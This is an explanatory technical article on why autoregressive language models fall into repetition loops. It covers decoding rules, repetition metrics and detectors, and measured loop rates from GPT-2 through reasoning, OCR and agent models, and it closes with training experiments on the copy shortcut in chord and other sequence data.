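# Degenerate repetition in autoregressive generation: why sequence models get stuck repeating themselves, and what penalties do about it

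## What degenerate repetition is and how it is measured

Degenerate repetition is a fault of models that produce a sequence one piece at a time. The model repeats a word, phrase or paragraph, usually until it reaches a length limit. Google's chatbot Gemini produced a widely shared example in the summer of 2025. After repeatedly failing to fix a user's coding bug, it produced a string of apologies and then, PC Gamer reported, the words "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025). The fault is older than such chatbots. In *Neural Text Generation*, Xie (2017) listed repetitive output among the common problems of neural networks that write text.

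### Generating a sequence token by token

The unit a model reads and emits is a token: a word, a piece of a word, a symbol, or a coded piece of sound or image. In autoregressive generation the model produces one token, appends it to everything that came before, and takes the longer sequence as the input for the next step. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of next-token probabilities:

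$$P(\text{sequence})=p(x_1)\times p(x_2\mid x_1)\times p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\times\cdots$$

At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and only four words can follow: "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "cat", with logits 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

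Developers usually train such a model by maximum likelihood. They adjust its parameters $\theta$ so that the training text becomes as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In training, the preceding tokens in this formula are the true ones from the data, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the training text continues with "mat", the loss at this step is $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$, and the next prediction starts from "the cat sat on the mat" whatever the model would have picked. In generation, the model continues from its own picks. Sebastian Raschka points out in an explainer on repetition loops that after a single poor pick, the model may have to continue a kind of text that was rare in training, and all later predictions build on that text.

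### From probabilities to a choice

A decoding rule picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "mat". Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each with every possible token, and retains the highest-scoring results. With room for two sequences, it would keep "mat" and "sofa". If the best continuation of "mat" had probability 0.4 and that of "sofa" had probability 0.9, the "sofa" sequence would then be more probable, at 0.27 compared with 0.20. Greedy decoding would miss that sequence because it had already chosen "mat".

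Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, which developers usually adjust first. Temperature divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. The last three methods are called truncation sampling, and each rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

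| Decoding rule | mat | sofa | roof | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Top-p and min-p give the same result here, but they differ when one token dominates. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, top-p at 0.9 would keep two tokens, while min-p would keep one because its cut-off would now be 0.16.

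Choosing "cat" as the next word repeats a word already in the text, and after "the cat sat on the cat" another "sat on the" is an easy continuation. In this toy case, "cat" is not the most likely candidate at first, so more randomness raises its chance of being chosen. Once a loop is under way, the reused word is the most likely candidate, and more randomness lowers its chance. Greedy decoding selects it every time, and a tight cut-off may leave no other word to sample.

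### What counts as degenerate

Repetition is degenerate when neither the task nor the content calls for it and the model tends to keep repeating once it starts. In a loop, the model generates the same span of tokens, called the loop's unit, several times in a row.

The repeated unit can be a word, a phrase or a whole sentence frame. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) printed greedy completions from a model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. A list of a song's languages ended in repetitions of "Portuguese", and a passage about a crashing aircraft kept repeating "We're going to crash". A basketball player's biography repeated a sentence frame, "he was named to" one team or another, with a new date each time. The Gemini output similarly varied a frame, naming a disgrace to a profession, a family, a species and a planet, before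 it began producing exact copies.

The repeated unit can also be an argument. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, working on a competition problem about pairing the letters A to L into two-letter words. The model counted the pairings correctly, then derived again and again that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated a single statement of that conclusion endlessly. On another problem, it made the same mistake several times, each time reaching a contradiction and starting over, so its reasoning looped even though each attempt moved forward.

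*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses a strict standard, counting a model as stuck only if content recurs and generation fails to end before the length cap. A restated point or a repeated equation followed by a normal ending does not qualify. This avoids flagging ordinary mathematics, but it also excludes a run of thirty copies that a chance sample happened to break.

The first half of the definition, about task and content, does most of its work on cases like these:

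- **Refrains.** A chorus returns because the form asks for it, and then the next verse begins. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, gave refrains, names and repeated labels a prompt family of their own, "necessary repetition", to see whether a remedy for loops damages text that ought to repeat.
- **JSON.** A hundred records in this format for structured data contain the same brackets and field names a hundred times, quite properly. If the records themselves are identical and nobody asked for duplicates, the output is degenerate even though every bracket is in place. Software that forces a model to write valid JSON does not help, as Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out, because a repeated record is still a valid record.
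- **Code.** Programs reuse identifiers and idioms on nearly every line, so overlap alone proves little. What matters is whether the fourth copy of a block has any function that the first three lack.
- **Digits.** The decimals of 1/7 run 142857 forever, so the correct answer to a request for a thousand of them is a loop. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, whose test set includes long division, count "numerical loops" of cycling digits separately from "statement loops" of recurring sentences. For the numerical kind a loop rate means little unless somebody also checks the arithmetic.

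If a user asks for a word fifty times, repetition becomes a fault only after the fiftieth copy. Models can often meet such requests. Chen and Wang wrote twelve tasks that require verbatim copies, such as repeating a sentence five or eight times or a chorus after each of four verses. With their developers' recommended settings, two open models produced the required number of copies in 95% and 91% of attempts. Models can also fail to repeat when asked. *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter* (Ameesha S, 2026) describes a voice chatbot that responded to a request to say "A" 100 times with odd noises and random words.

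Some loops have little to do with the model. Raschka lists several bugs in the surrounding program that cause them: code that appends the whole response again at each step, the wrong end-of-turn marker, and a stopping rule that checks only the latest token when the stop string spans several. The output looks the same as when the model itself causes the loop, so a sensible first step is to log the token IDs and confirm that each step adds exactly one.

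Degenerate repetition is distinct from mode collapse and model collapse. Mode collapse is similarity across separate samples. A model asked the same question twenty times gives nearly the same answer each time, even if no single answer repeats itself. Researchers can measure this with Self-BLEU, which scores how many n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) each output shares with all the others. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, top-k sampling with $k=40$ gave more similar outputs than human text (0.39 against 0.31 on Self-BLEU), but its repetition rate stayed below 1%. Model collapse is the decay of models over successive rounds of training, when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote and the rarer parts of the original data drop out, whereas degenerate repetition can occur in a single output of a model that nobody has retrained. The two may still be connected, because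 duplicate records and templated synthetic responses in the training data can make repetitive patterns more probable, as Raschka notes.

### Counting repeated n-grams

Welleck and colleagues score a continuation by the share of its n-grams that are duplicates:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Take "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat" and treat each word as a token. The ten words contain seven 4-grams. The first four are all different ("the cat sat on", "cat sat on the", "sat on the cat", "on the cat sat") and the other three are copies, so seq-rep-4 is $1-4/7\approx 0.43$. Distinct-n, a common measure of diversity, is the fraction itself:

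$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-4 of the same sentence is therefore 0.57. On a single output, the two measures give the same information. But some evaluators pool many outputs before counting, and a low distinct-n may then come from mode collapse even if no single output contains a loop.

For a sense of scale, Welleck and colleagues found a seq-rep-4 of 0.006 in human-written Wikipedia text and 0.442 in their model's greedy continuations of 100 tokens. The average conceals a dependence on the size of the unit. If a continuation of $N$ tokens loops from the very first one with a unit of $L$ distinct tokens, it contains only $L$ distinct n-grams (provided it is long enough to contain them all), and

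$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1-\frac{L}{N-n+1}$$

With $N=100$ and $n=4$, this comes to 0.99 for a repeated token, 0.79 for a repeated 20-token sentence and 0.38 for a repeated 60-token paragraph, although all three outputs are equally stuck. Small variations between repeats also lower the score. The crash passage scored 0.787 and the basketball biography 0.277, since every new date or team creates new 4-grams. The score also tends to rise with length in text without degenerate repetition, because stock phrases recur, so scores are comparable only between outputs of the same length.

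Weidmann and colleagues prefer a measure that follows generation step by step. For a candidate token $v$ they find the longest stretch at the end of the current context that also occurred earlier with $v$ right after it, and call its length $n_t(v)$. The suffix-extension rate at length $L$ is the share of steps at which the token actually chosen extends a match of at least that length:

$$\text{SER@}L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\left[n_t(x_{t+1})\ge L\right]$$

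In the cat sentence, the ninth word, "the", extends a four-word match, and the tenth, "cat", extends a five-word match. The eighth extends only a three-word match, so it does not count. With all ten words counted as steps, SER@4 is 0.2. This is lower than seq-rep-4 because a token counts only if it extends a match of at least four tokens. The earlier occurrence can also be in the prompt, so quoting the user's text raises the rate.

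Under this definition, SER@4 should be zero when a decoding rule forbids every repeated 4-gram, because no token can extend a four-token match. Weidmann and colleagues report 0.043 under such a rule. Their software probably counts something slightly looser than the written formula, which is a reason to compare their numbers with one another rather than with results from a new implementation.

Welleck and colleagues also measured how much reuse is normal. In human text, 49% of words had already appeared among the preceding 128. Given the true text so far, their model's top prediction was such a word 62% of the time. Single-token counts therefore include a lot of legitimate reuse, and longer n-grams distinguish human text from model text far better.

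### Detecting loops

Rates describe a body of text, but measuring the share of outputs that loop requires a yes-or-no test with explicit thresholds. Chen and Wang flag an output if a span of at least 4 tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row and the copies together cover at least 60 tokens. A 12-token line meets these criteria at its fifth copy, and a 4-token phrase at its fifteenth. The cat sentence, with two and a half copies of a four-word unit, is well below the thresholds.

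The measured loop rate depends a good deal on the thresholds. Chen and Wang recounted the same 1,780 outputs under five versions of their rule. With the loosest thresholds, 3 copies and 30 tokens, they found 309 loops (17%). They found 233 (13%) with their chosen version and 169 (9%) with the strictest, 10 copies and 150 tokens.

Other researchers choose thresholds to suit the text they study. Holtzman and colleagues, working with passages of up to 200 tokens, looked for a phrase of two or more tokens that repeats at least three times at the end of the output. Pipis and colleagues, whose reasoning models write far longer texts, require some 30-gram to appear at least 20 times, in a row or not. Under their rule, a looping 12-token sentence must run for 258 tokens before it counts, compared with 60 under Chen and Wang's. The stricter rule suits mathematics, where derivations constantly reuse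 expressions, but a 500-token argument repeated word for word would have to run for over 9,500 tokens before it counted. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) requires the same 10-gram to appear three times within 100 tokens, at equal spacing, after at least 50 tokens free of repetition. A table with rows of equal length and enough fixed wording would also meet these criteria.

*LoopGuard* (2026) measures repetition without defining a repeated unit. It uses two thresholds: fewer than 20% of the generated tokens are distinct, and the compression ratio, a measure of how far a lossless compressor can shrink the text, falls to 0.12. Such measures tolerate small changes between copies, but they are less reliable for long texts because the share of distinct tokens falls as common words recur.

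Exact matching misses repetition when the copies vary. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes lists in which the same phrase fills line after line while the line number changes and the last word alternates between "Minor" and "Major". A detector that looks for an exact period in the tokens misses these lists, so the evaluation adds a second detector for the recurring phrase and reports these "list-collapse" loops separately from "tight" ones. It also checks whether the printed text ends with at least four consecutive copies of a unit 8 to 120 characters long.

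None of these measures detects a loop in which the model repeats an idea in different words. The reasoning model that kept deriving the same fact in new words would score well on distinct-4 and pass most of these detectors until it began repeating the same wording. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which targets exact continuations and does not address semantic repetition. To detect semantic repetition, Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of the network's internal activations over its tokens, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, and tracked the order in which the model visited them. In a loop from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the cluster labels began to cycle well before the text repeated verbatim. The method requires access to the model's internals and a choice of how many clusters to use. A cycle also does not by itself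 show a fault, because a sound proof by cases returns to the same kind of step many times.

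## Observed output: how often models loop, from GPT-2 to current systems

Most later work starts from a 2019 comparison by Holtzman and colleagues. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the opening words of web pages it had not seen in training. The model wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each of several decoding rules, and the researchers compared these with human text.

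One prompt began a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, keeping 32 partial sequences, soon produced the name of a Mexican university and then kept repeating it. Pure sampling avoided the loop but became incoherent, turning the unicorns into Bolivian cattle and quoting a professor who complained about television reporters.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Outputs ending in a loop |
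|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 sequences | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

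A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Loops become rarer as perplexity rises towards that of human text, and above that level the output becomes incoherent.

This table overstates beam search's advantage over greedy decoding. Wider beams looped less, largely because their outputs were shorter and so had little room for the three copies that the detector required. With 64 or more sequences, the best-scoring continuation of the unicorn story was to stop at once.

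### Why the most probable text is not typical text

Holtzman and colleagues could rule out a search failure as the cause of the repetition, because GPT-2 assigned human text far lower probability than the repetitive text that beam search found. The perplexities in the table correspond to an average probability of about 0.08 per token for human text and 0.68 for beam search output. Over 200 tokens, text averaging 0.68 per token is about $10^{184}$ times as probable as text averaging 0.08.

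A biased coin shows how this can happen without any error in the model. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with probability $0.6^{100}\approx 6.5\times10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about ten million times less probable. But there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ such sequences, so together they come up 8% of the time, while 100 heads almost never occurs. Greedy decoding always gives heads because it picks the more probable outcome at each toss, whereas sampling gives a mixture of heads and tails.

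Human text seldom stays at high probability for many tokens in a row before dropping to a less likely, more informative word. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a property of language itself. They cited the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation describe how speakers avoid stating the obvious. If so, people would have little reason to write a text in which every word is as predictable as possible. They also concluded that larger models or better architectures, trained on the same word-by-word objective, were unlikely to solve the problem.

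The coin example explains only part of this. Coin tosses are independent, so the most likely outcome is the same every time, whereas a language model's most likely next word changes with the context. For greedy text to loop, the model must keep giving high probability to words it has just produced. Holtzman and colleagues also observed this self-reinforcement, with the probability of a phrase rising each time it was repeated.

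### Reasoning models on tasks chosen to make them loop

Pipis and colleagues note that looping became less of a problem in chatbots trained to follow instructions, but returned in severe form with reasoning models. In January 2026, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a looping benchmark of 700 problems split evenly among seven tasks. Three are arithmetic to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four need a lot of bookkeeping: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, route planning on a grid, and logic puzzles about who knows what. Every problem comes with an instruction to write out each step.

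The researchers counted a numerical loop when a repeating run of digits exceeded 500 tokens, and a statement loop when a group of sentences recurred often enough. They ran 20 open models at three sampling settings. Truncation was looser at higher temperatures, so the columns below do not isolate the effect of temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
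| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 56% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 15% | 25% | 6% |

More randomness usually reduced looping, but Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, looped more at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6 because its numerical loops increased. The last two models in the table are ordinary instruction-following models, and nearly all their loops were numerical. At the middle temperature, statement loops appeared in 4% to 45% of outputs from the twelve reasoning models and in less than 3% from the eight others. Model size predicted little about how often a model looped.

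Commercial models did better at their default settings. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, compared with 12% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 23% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Claude and Gemini looped slightly more with reasoning switched off, so reasoning did not raise the rate in every model. Newer versions of both have since been released.

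These rates come from prompts designed to cause loops. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for American high-school students, and 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, no open model looped on more than 10% of either set at the middle setting. Claude and Gemini did not loop at all. Zero loops in 230 problems is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean many loops in a service with millions of users.

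Some of the traps are also defective. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the problems and print one example of each task, and three of the seven examples have faults that bear on the loop rate:

- The square-root example asks for 700 decimals of √99980001. This number is exactly 9999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. The 500-token threshold rests on the premise that no problem needs more than 500 digits. If a model's vocabulary encodes each digit as one token, the detector would count the right answer as a loop.
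- The route-planning example has no solution. Each move changes the sum of the coordinates by one, and every point whose sum is divisible by 3 is forbidden, apart from the start and the goal. The start has sum 0 and the goal 36, so any route would have to cross a forbidden point with sum 3.
- In the logic example, sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, and each can see the other numbers in the same row. The host announces that every row adds up to 50. Each logician could find the missing number by subtraction in the first round, yet according to the puzzle all of them remain ignorant for 35 rounds.

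If impossible problems are common in LoopBench, it partly measures how models respond to questions without an answer. Looping on such a problem is still a failure, because a good system would report the contradiction and stop.

The outputs also contain signs of what comes before a loop. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping outputs with 50 normal ones and found that words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually dense just before a statement loop, as the model abandoned one attempt after another. They then tried to predict loops from the network's internal activations. A linear classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is positive if the activations resemble those inside a loop. A running total accumulates the excess over a normal level $r$ and never falls below zero:

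$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

The system raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of statement loops an average of about 37 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. These results are respectable on a test set with equal numbers of looping and normal outputs. If only 5 outputs in 100 loop, however, typical values from these ranges would give about seven false alarms for every correct one.

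The researchers could often end a loop by inserting an instruction to conclude and answer. With numerical loops, 58% to 80% of the interrupted outputs, depending on the model, then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens. These percentages include every output that finished, and many of the answers may have been wrong.

### How much of the output is waste

A loop rate counts a 600-token loop the same as a 30,000-token one. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted wasted tokens instead. They split each chain of thought at its blank lines and used a small separate model to turn each piece into a vector that represents its meaning. If a piece had a similarity of at least 0.99 to any earlier piece, they counted all its tokens as waste. This method catches slight rewordings that an exact n-gram count would miss, but it can also count a legitimate second look at the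 same equation as waste.

In tests of three small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model R1, between 57% and 63% of generated tokens were wasted on repetition at temperature 0 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. When repetition was counted in pieces of text instead of tokens, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced it in the 7-billion-parameter model from 73% to 25% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 24% to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

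The share of tokens wasted on loops also depends on the token limit, so it can be large even when few outputs loop. Suppose one output in ten gets stuck at token 2,000 and runs to the limit, while the other nine end normally at 2,000. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 23% of all tokens are wasted. With a limit of 32,000, the figure is 60%, although the model loops just as often.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether models recover from loops. They found the point in each output where repeated pieces begin to follow one another, and measured how much of the remaining text was repetition. For the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, the share was 96% at temperature 0, so the model almost never escaped the loop. At temperature 0.6, the share was 43% on GPQA-Diamond and 14% on competition mathematics. The paper's claim that a model is unlikely to escape a loop therefore holds for deterministic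 decoding, but much less well for sampling.

Their most discussed finding comes from a linear classifier trained on the models' internal states. For each model, they collected 1,000 chains of thought, recorded the last layer's output at every blank line, and trained the classifier to tell whether that line came before or after the repetition started. It was right about 94% of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 78% of the time on competition mathematics at temperature 0.6. This is evidence that repetition can be detected from the activations with a simple formula, but it doesn't establish that the models are "self-aware" of being trapped, as the paper describes them. A network that receives nearly the same text again will have nearly the same activations, and Duan and colleagues found that deep inside a loop, the activations for the same word in successive copies were almost identical.

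Xie and colleagues ran the classifier during generation, cut the output after two flagged pieces in a row, and added a prompt to finish the answer within a fixed budget. At temperature 0, this shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond outputs by 54%, from about 13,000 tokens to 6,000, and accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At temperature 0.6, where there was less to cut, outputs were 14% shorter and accuracy did not change. On GSM8K at temperature 0.6, cutting without the prompt lowered accuracy from 90% to 78%, and adding the prompt restored it.

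### Reading documents and describing code

Small models loop even when transcribing a scanned page. Holtzman and colleagues expected repetition to matter less in tasks where the input largely fixes the output, such as translation and summarisation, and a scanned page fixes the output more tightly than the input in either of those tasks.

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran ten openly available models on 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese, including handwriting and legal documents. They counted an output as degenerate only if it reached the 8,192-token limit and contained repeated passages.

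| Model, as released | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7% |
| Dots OCR | 6.9% |
| GLM-OCR | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped least but scored only 0.55 out of 1 for accuracy, far below olmOCR's 0.82, so a low loop rate does not imply a good transcript. Most of these models were tested outside their strongest languages, so the rates may be lower on English pages. The researchers work for Dharma-AI, which developed two specialised models that looped on one and two of the 496 pages. They say these two models also looped less often than commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they give accuracy scores but no loop rates for the commercial systems.

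For whoever runs such a system, the larger problem is wasted computing capacity. A looping request occupies memory and processor time until it reaches the limit, so the server can handle fewer other requests. Cardoso and colleagues report that a single degenerate request can nearly double the computing time for the whole batch of requests it arrives with.

An account from inside a company describes the same effect. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, describe a system at Sunline, a banking-software firm in Shenzhen, that explains the code behind financial transactions. Processing normally took about 28 minutes, but in 75% to 80% of test runs it took between 40 and 160. The logs showed that the model was repeating itself up to the token limit. It did so in three ways:

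- When it listed business rules, it went through the kinds of account restriction one by one, reached the end and started again, with the rule numbers still rising.
- When it listed which methods a piece of code calls, it repeated the name of a single copying function for line after line.
- When it wrote the code for a flow chart, it correctly closed its open conditions with "endif" and then continued to write "endif".

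The 75% to 80% rate is per run, and each run covers 20 transactions with at least one model call each. If calls fail independently, a 7% chance of looping per call is enough to spoil three in four runs of 20 calls. With 200 calls per run, 0.7% is enough, so a fault that looks rare in a benchmark can affect most runs of a batch process.

Wang and colleagues had been using greedy decoding because the company wanted the same answer every time. Switching to beam search with five sequences removed the loops, but only with a setting that ends the search once five finished candidates exist. Without it, 60% of outputs still looped. This result is largely compatible with GPT-2's looping under beam search, because a search that stops at the first finished candidates favours outputs that end, and a loop never ends. Such a search can also favour outputs that end too soon, which a loop rate does not measure.

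### Settings, limits and defaults

The rates so far range from under 1% to 92%, and much of the spread comes from how they were measured. If a model repeats a paragraph six times and then finishes normally, Xie and colleagues would count five of the six copies as waste. Chen and Wang's rule from the previous section would flag the output, but Cardoso and colleagues would not, because it never reached the token limit.

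Longer outputs have more chances to loop. Suppose, for illustration, that a loop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at each token and never ends. Then 0.2% of outputs would contain a loop after 200 tokens (the length of the GPT-2 passages), 8% after 8,192 tokens, and 27% after 32,000. Reasoning models write far more than GPT-2 did, so part of their higher rate may be due to length alone. The same problem affects the LoopBench comparison between reasoning models and others. The two groups differ in training, style and output length, and loop counts cannot separate the effects of these differences.

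According to Pipis and colleagues, most providers of reasoning models recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid looping. They cite the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. A test at temperature 0 therefore shows how a model behaves when used against its developer's advice. Such tests are still informative, because users who need reproducible answers, as at Sunline, often choose that setting.

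Reported looping rates may also reflect a remedy already in use. Duan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which mildly reduces the scores of tokens already used, to every open model at every temperature, so their rates measure the looping that remained. The commercial models ran at their providers' defaults, so part of their advantage may come from the settings. Sometimes the intended settings don't reach the model. Wang and colleagues found that FastChat, one program in their system, did not pass the decoding parameters correctly to the program that ran the model.

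### Agents that repeat a failed action

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The detectors described so far can miss an agent's loops, because the agent repeats an action while each message may be short and well formed.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier call's arguments and returns the same result. Requiring the same result matters because it can be sensible to repeat a call, for example to check again whether a download has finished. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to count clusters of servers and mark each server it visited. It asked for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it was given, and got the same coordinates each time.

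Rates vary as widely as for text:

- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts identical calls on three or more consecutive turns. One anonymised model made them in 12.4% of its attempts and another in 28.9%.
- In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), one repeated call is enough. Google's Gemini-3-Flash made one in 30% to 45% of question-answering tasks when it planned step by step, often after a call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned further ahead, the rate was 1.9% on one set of questions and 5.9% on another.
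- *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) ignores the first two occurrences of a step and counts from the third. An agent model called Jev repeated steps in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks, 64 of 100 map tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. The same model had picked the right tool in all 200 cases of a test that required only a single choice.

Most tasks with repetition failed (30 of the 44, 61 of the 64 and 44 of the 51). A hard task could produce both repetition and failure, so these counts don't show that one causes the other. They also don't show why an agent would retry something that has just failed. Perhaps it does not understand the error message.

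Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested that guess by changing what the agent reads. The test used six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a context $C$, a call $a$ that fails and the resulting error message $o$, Gumaan compared the probability of writing the call before and after the failure appears in the transcript:

$$G=\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C,a,o)$$

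$G$ was negative for all six models, whereas it would be positive if the error message had discouraged the failed call. Each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable on average, and among four candidate actions the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The earlier rate was zero partly because Gumaan planted the mistakes, such as a missing argument or a pluralized tool name, so that every model faced the same ones, and a model was unlikely to make that particular mistake unprompted.

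Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that indicated neither success nor failure. The presence of the call in the transcript alone accounted for 83% of the increase, so misreading the error is a minor part of the problem for models of this size. It is unclear whether the same holds for a model like Gemini-3-Flash.

The result also predicts which repairs should work. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and all exact repeats under greedy decoding. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt and restarting from a clean transcript made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because deterministic decoding produces the same call from the same context.

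## Training experiments: why repeating the last output is easy to learn

In many kinds of sequence, the last output is an excellent guess at the next one. A chord usually lasts several beats, and a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. A model trained on such data can reach a low loss by predicting no change. With this copy shortcut, the model approximates the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

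### A sequence that changes on one step in twenty

Suppose a sequence repeats the previous symbol on 95% of its steps and changes on the other 5%. Always predicting the previous symbol is then right 95% of the time, and no model can do better if the earlier symbols don't indicate when a change is due. The best possible model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the true frequencies, so it gives the previous symbol a probability of 0.95 at every step.

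Greedy decoding from this model repeats the first symbol indefinitely, just as it would always give heads for a coin biased towards heads. Sampling from the model changes the symbol on 5% of steps, so the runs average 20 symbols, as they do in the data.

Developers can try to correct this by giving the change steps more weight in the training loss. If each of them counts $w$ times, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a change with probability

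$$q=\frac{0.05\,w}{0.05\,w+0.95}$$

This exceeds one half only when $w$ is greater than 19. With a weight of 10, greedy output would still never change, while sampled output would change on 34% of steps instead of 5%. With a weight above 19, greedy output would change on every step, which is no better. The threshold is 19 only if there is a single alternative symbol. If a change could lead to any of 24 equally likely symbols, the weight would have to exceed 456 for any one of them to become more likely than the previous symbol.

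Chord data come close to these conditions. *Multi-Step Chord Sequence Prediction Based on Aggregated Multi-Scale Encoder-Decoder Network* (2019) observes that chords repeat so often in these data that a model can reduce its error most easily by learning to copy its input. Korzeniowski and Widmer (2017), in *On the Futility of Learning Complex Frame-Level Language Models for Chord Recognition*, had already measured the effect on pop songs, using ten chord labels per second. They compared a Markov chain, a table of how often one label follows another, with a recurrent neural network that could use a longer history.

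The network was hardly better than the Markov chain. When the chord stayed the same, both models gave it a probability of about 0.96. When it changed, the network typically gave the new chord a probability of 0.0054 and the Markov chain 0.0044, both well below the 0.04 of a random guess among the 25 labels. Judging from the reported averages, the chord changed on about 4% of steps.

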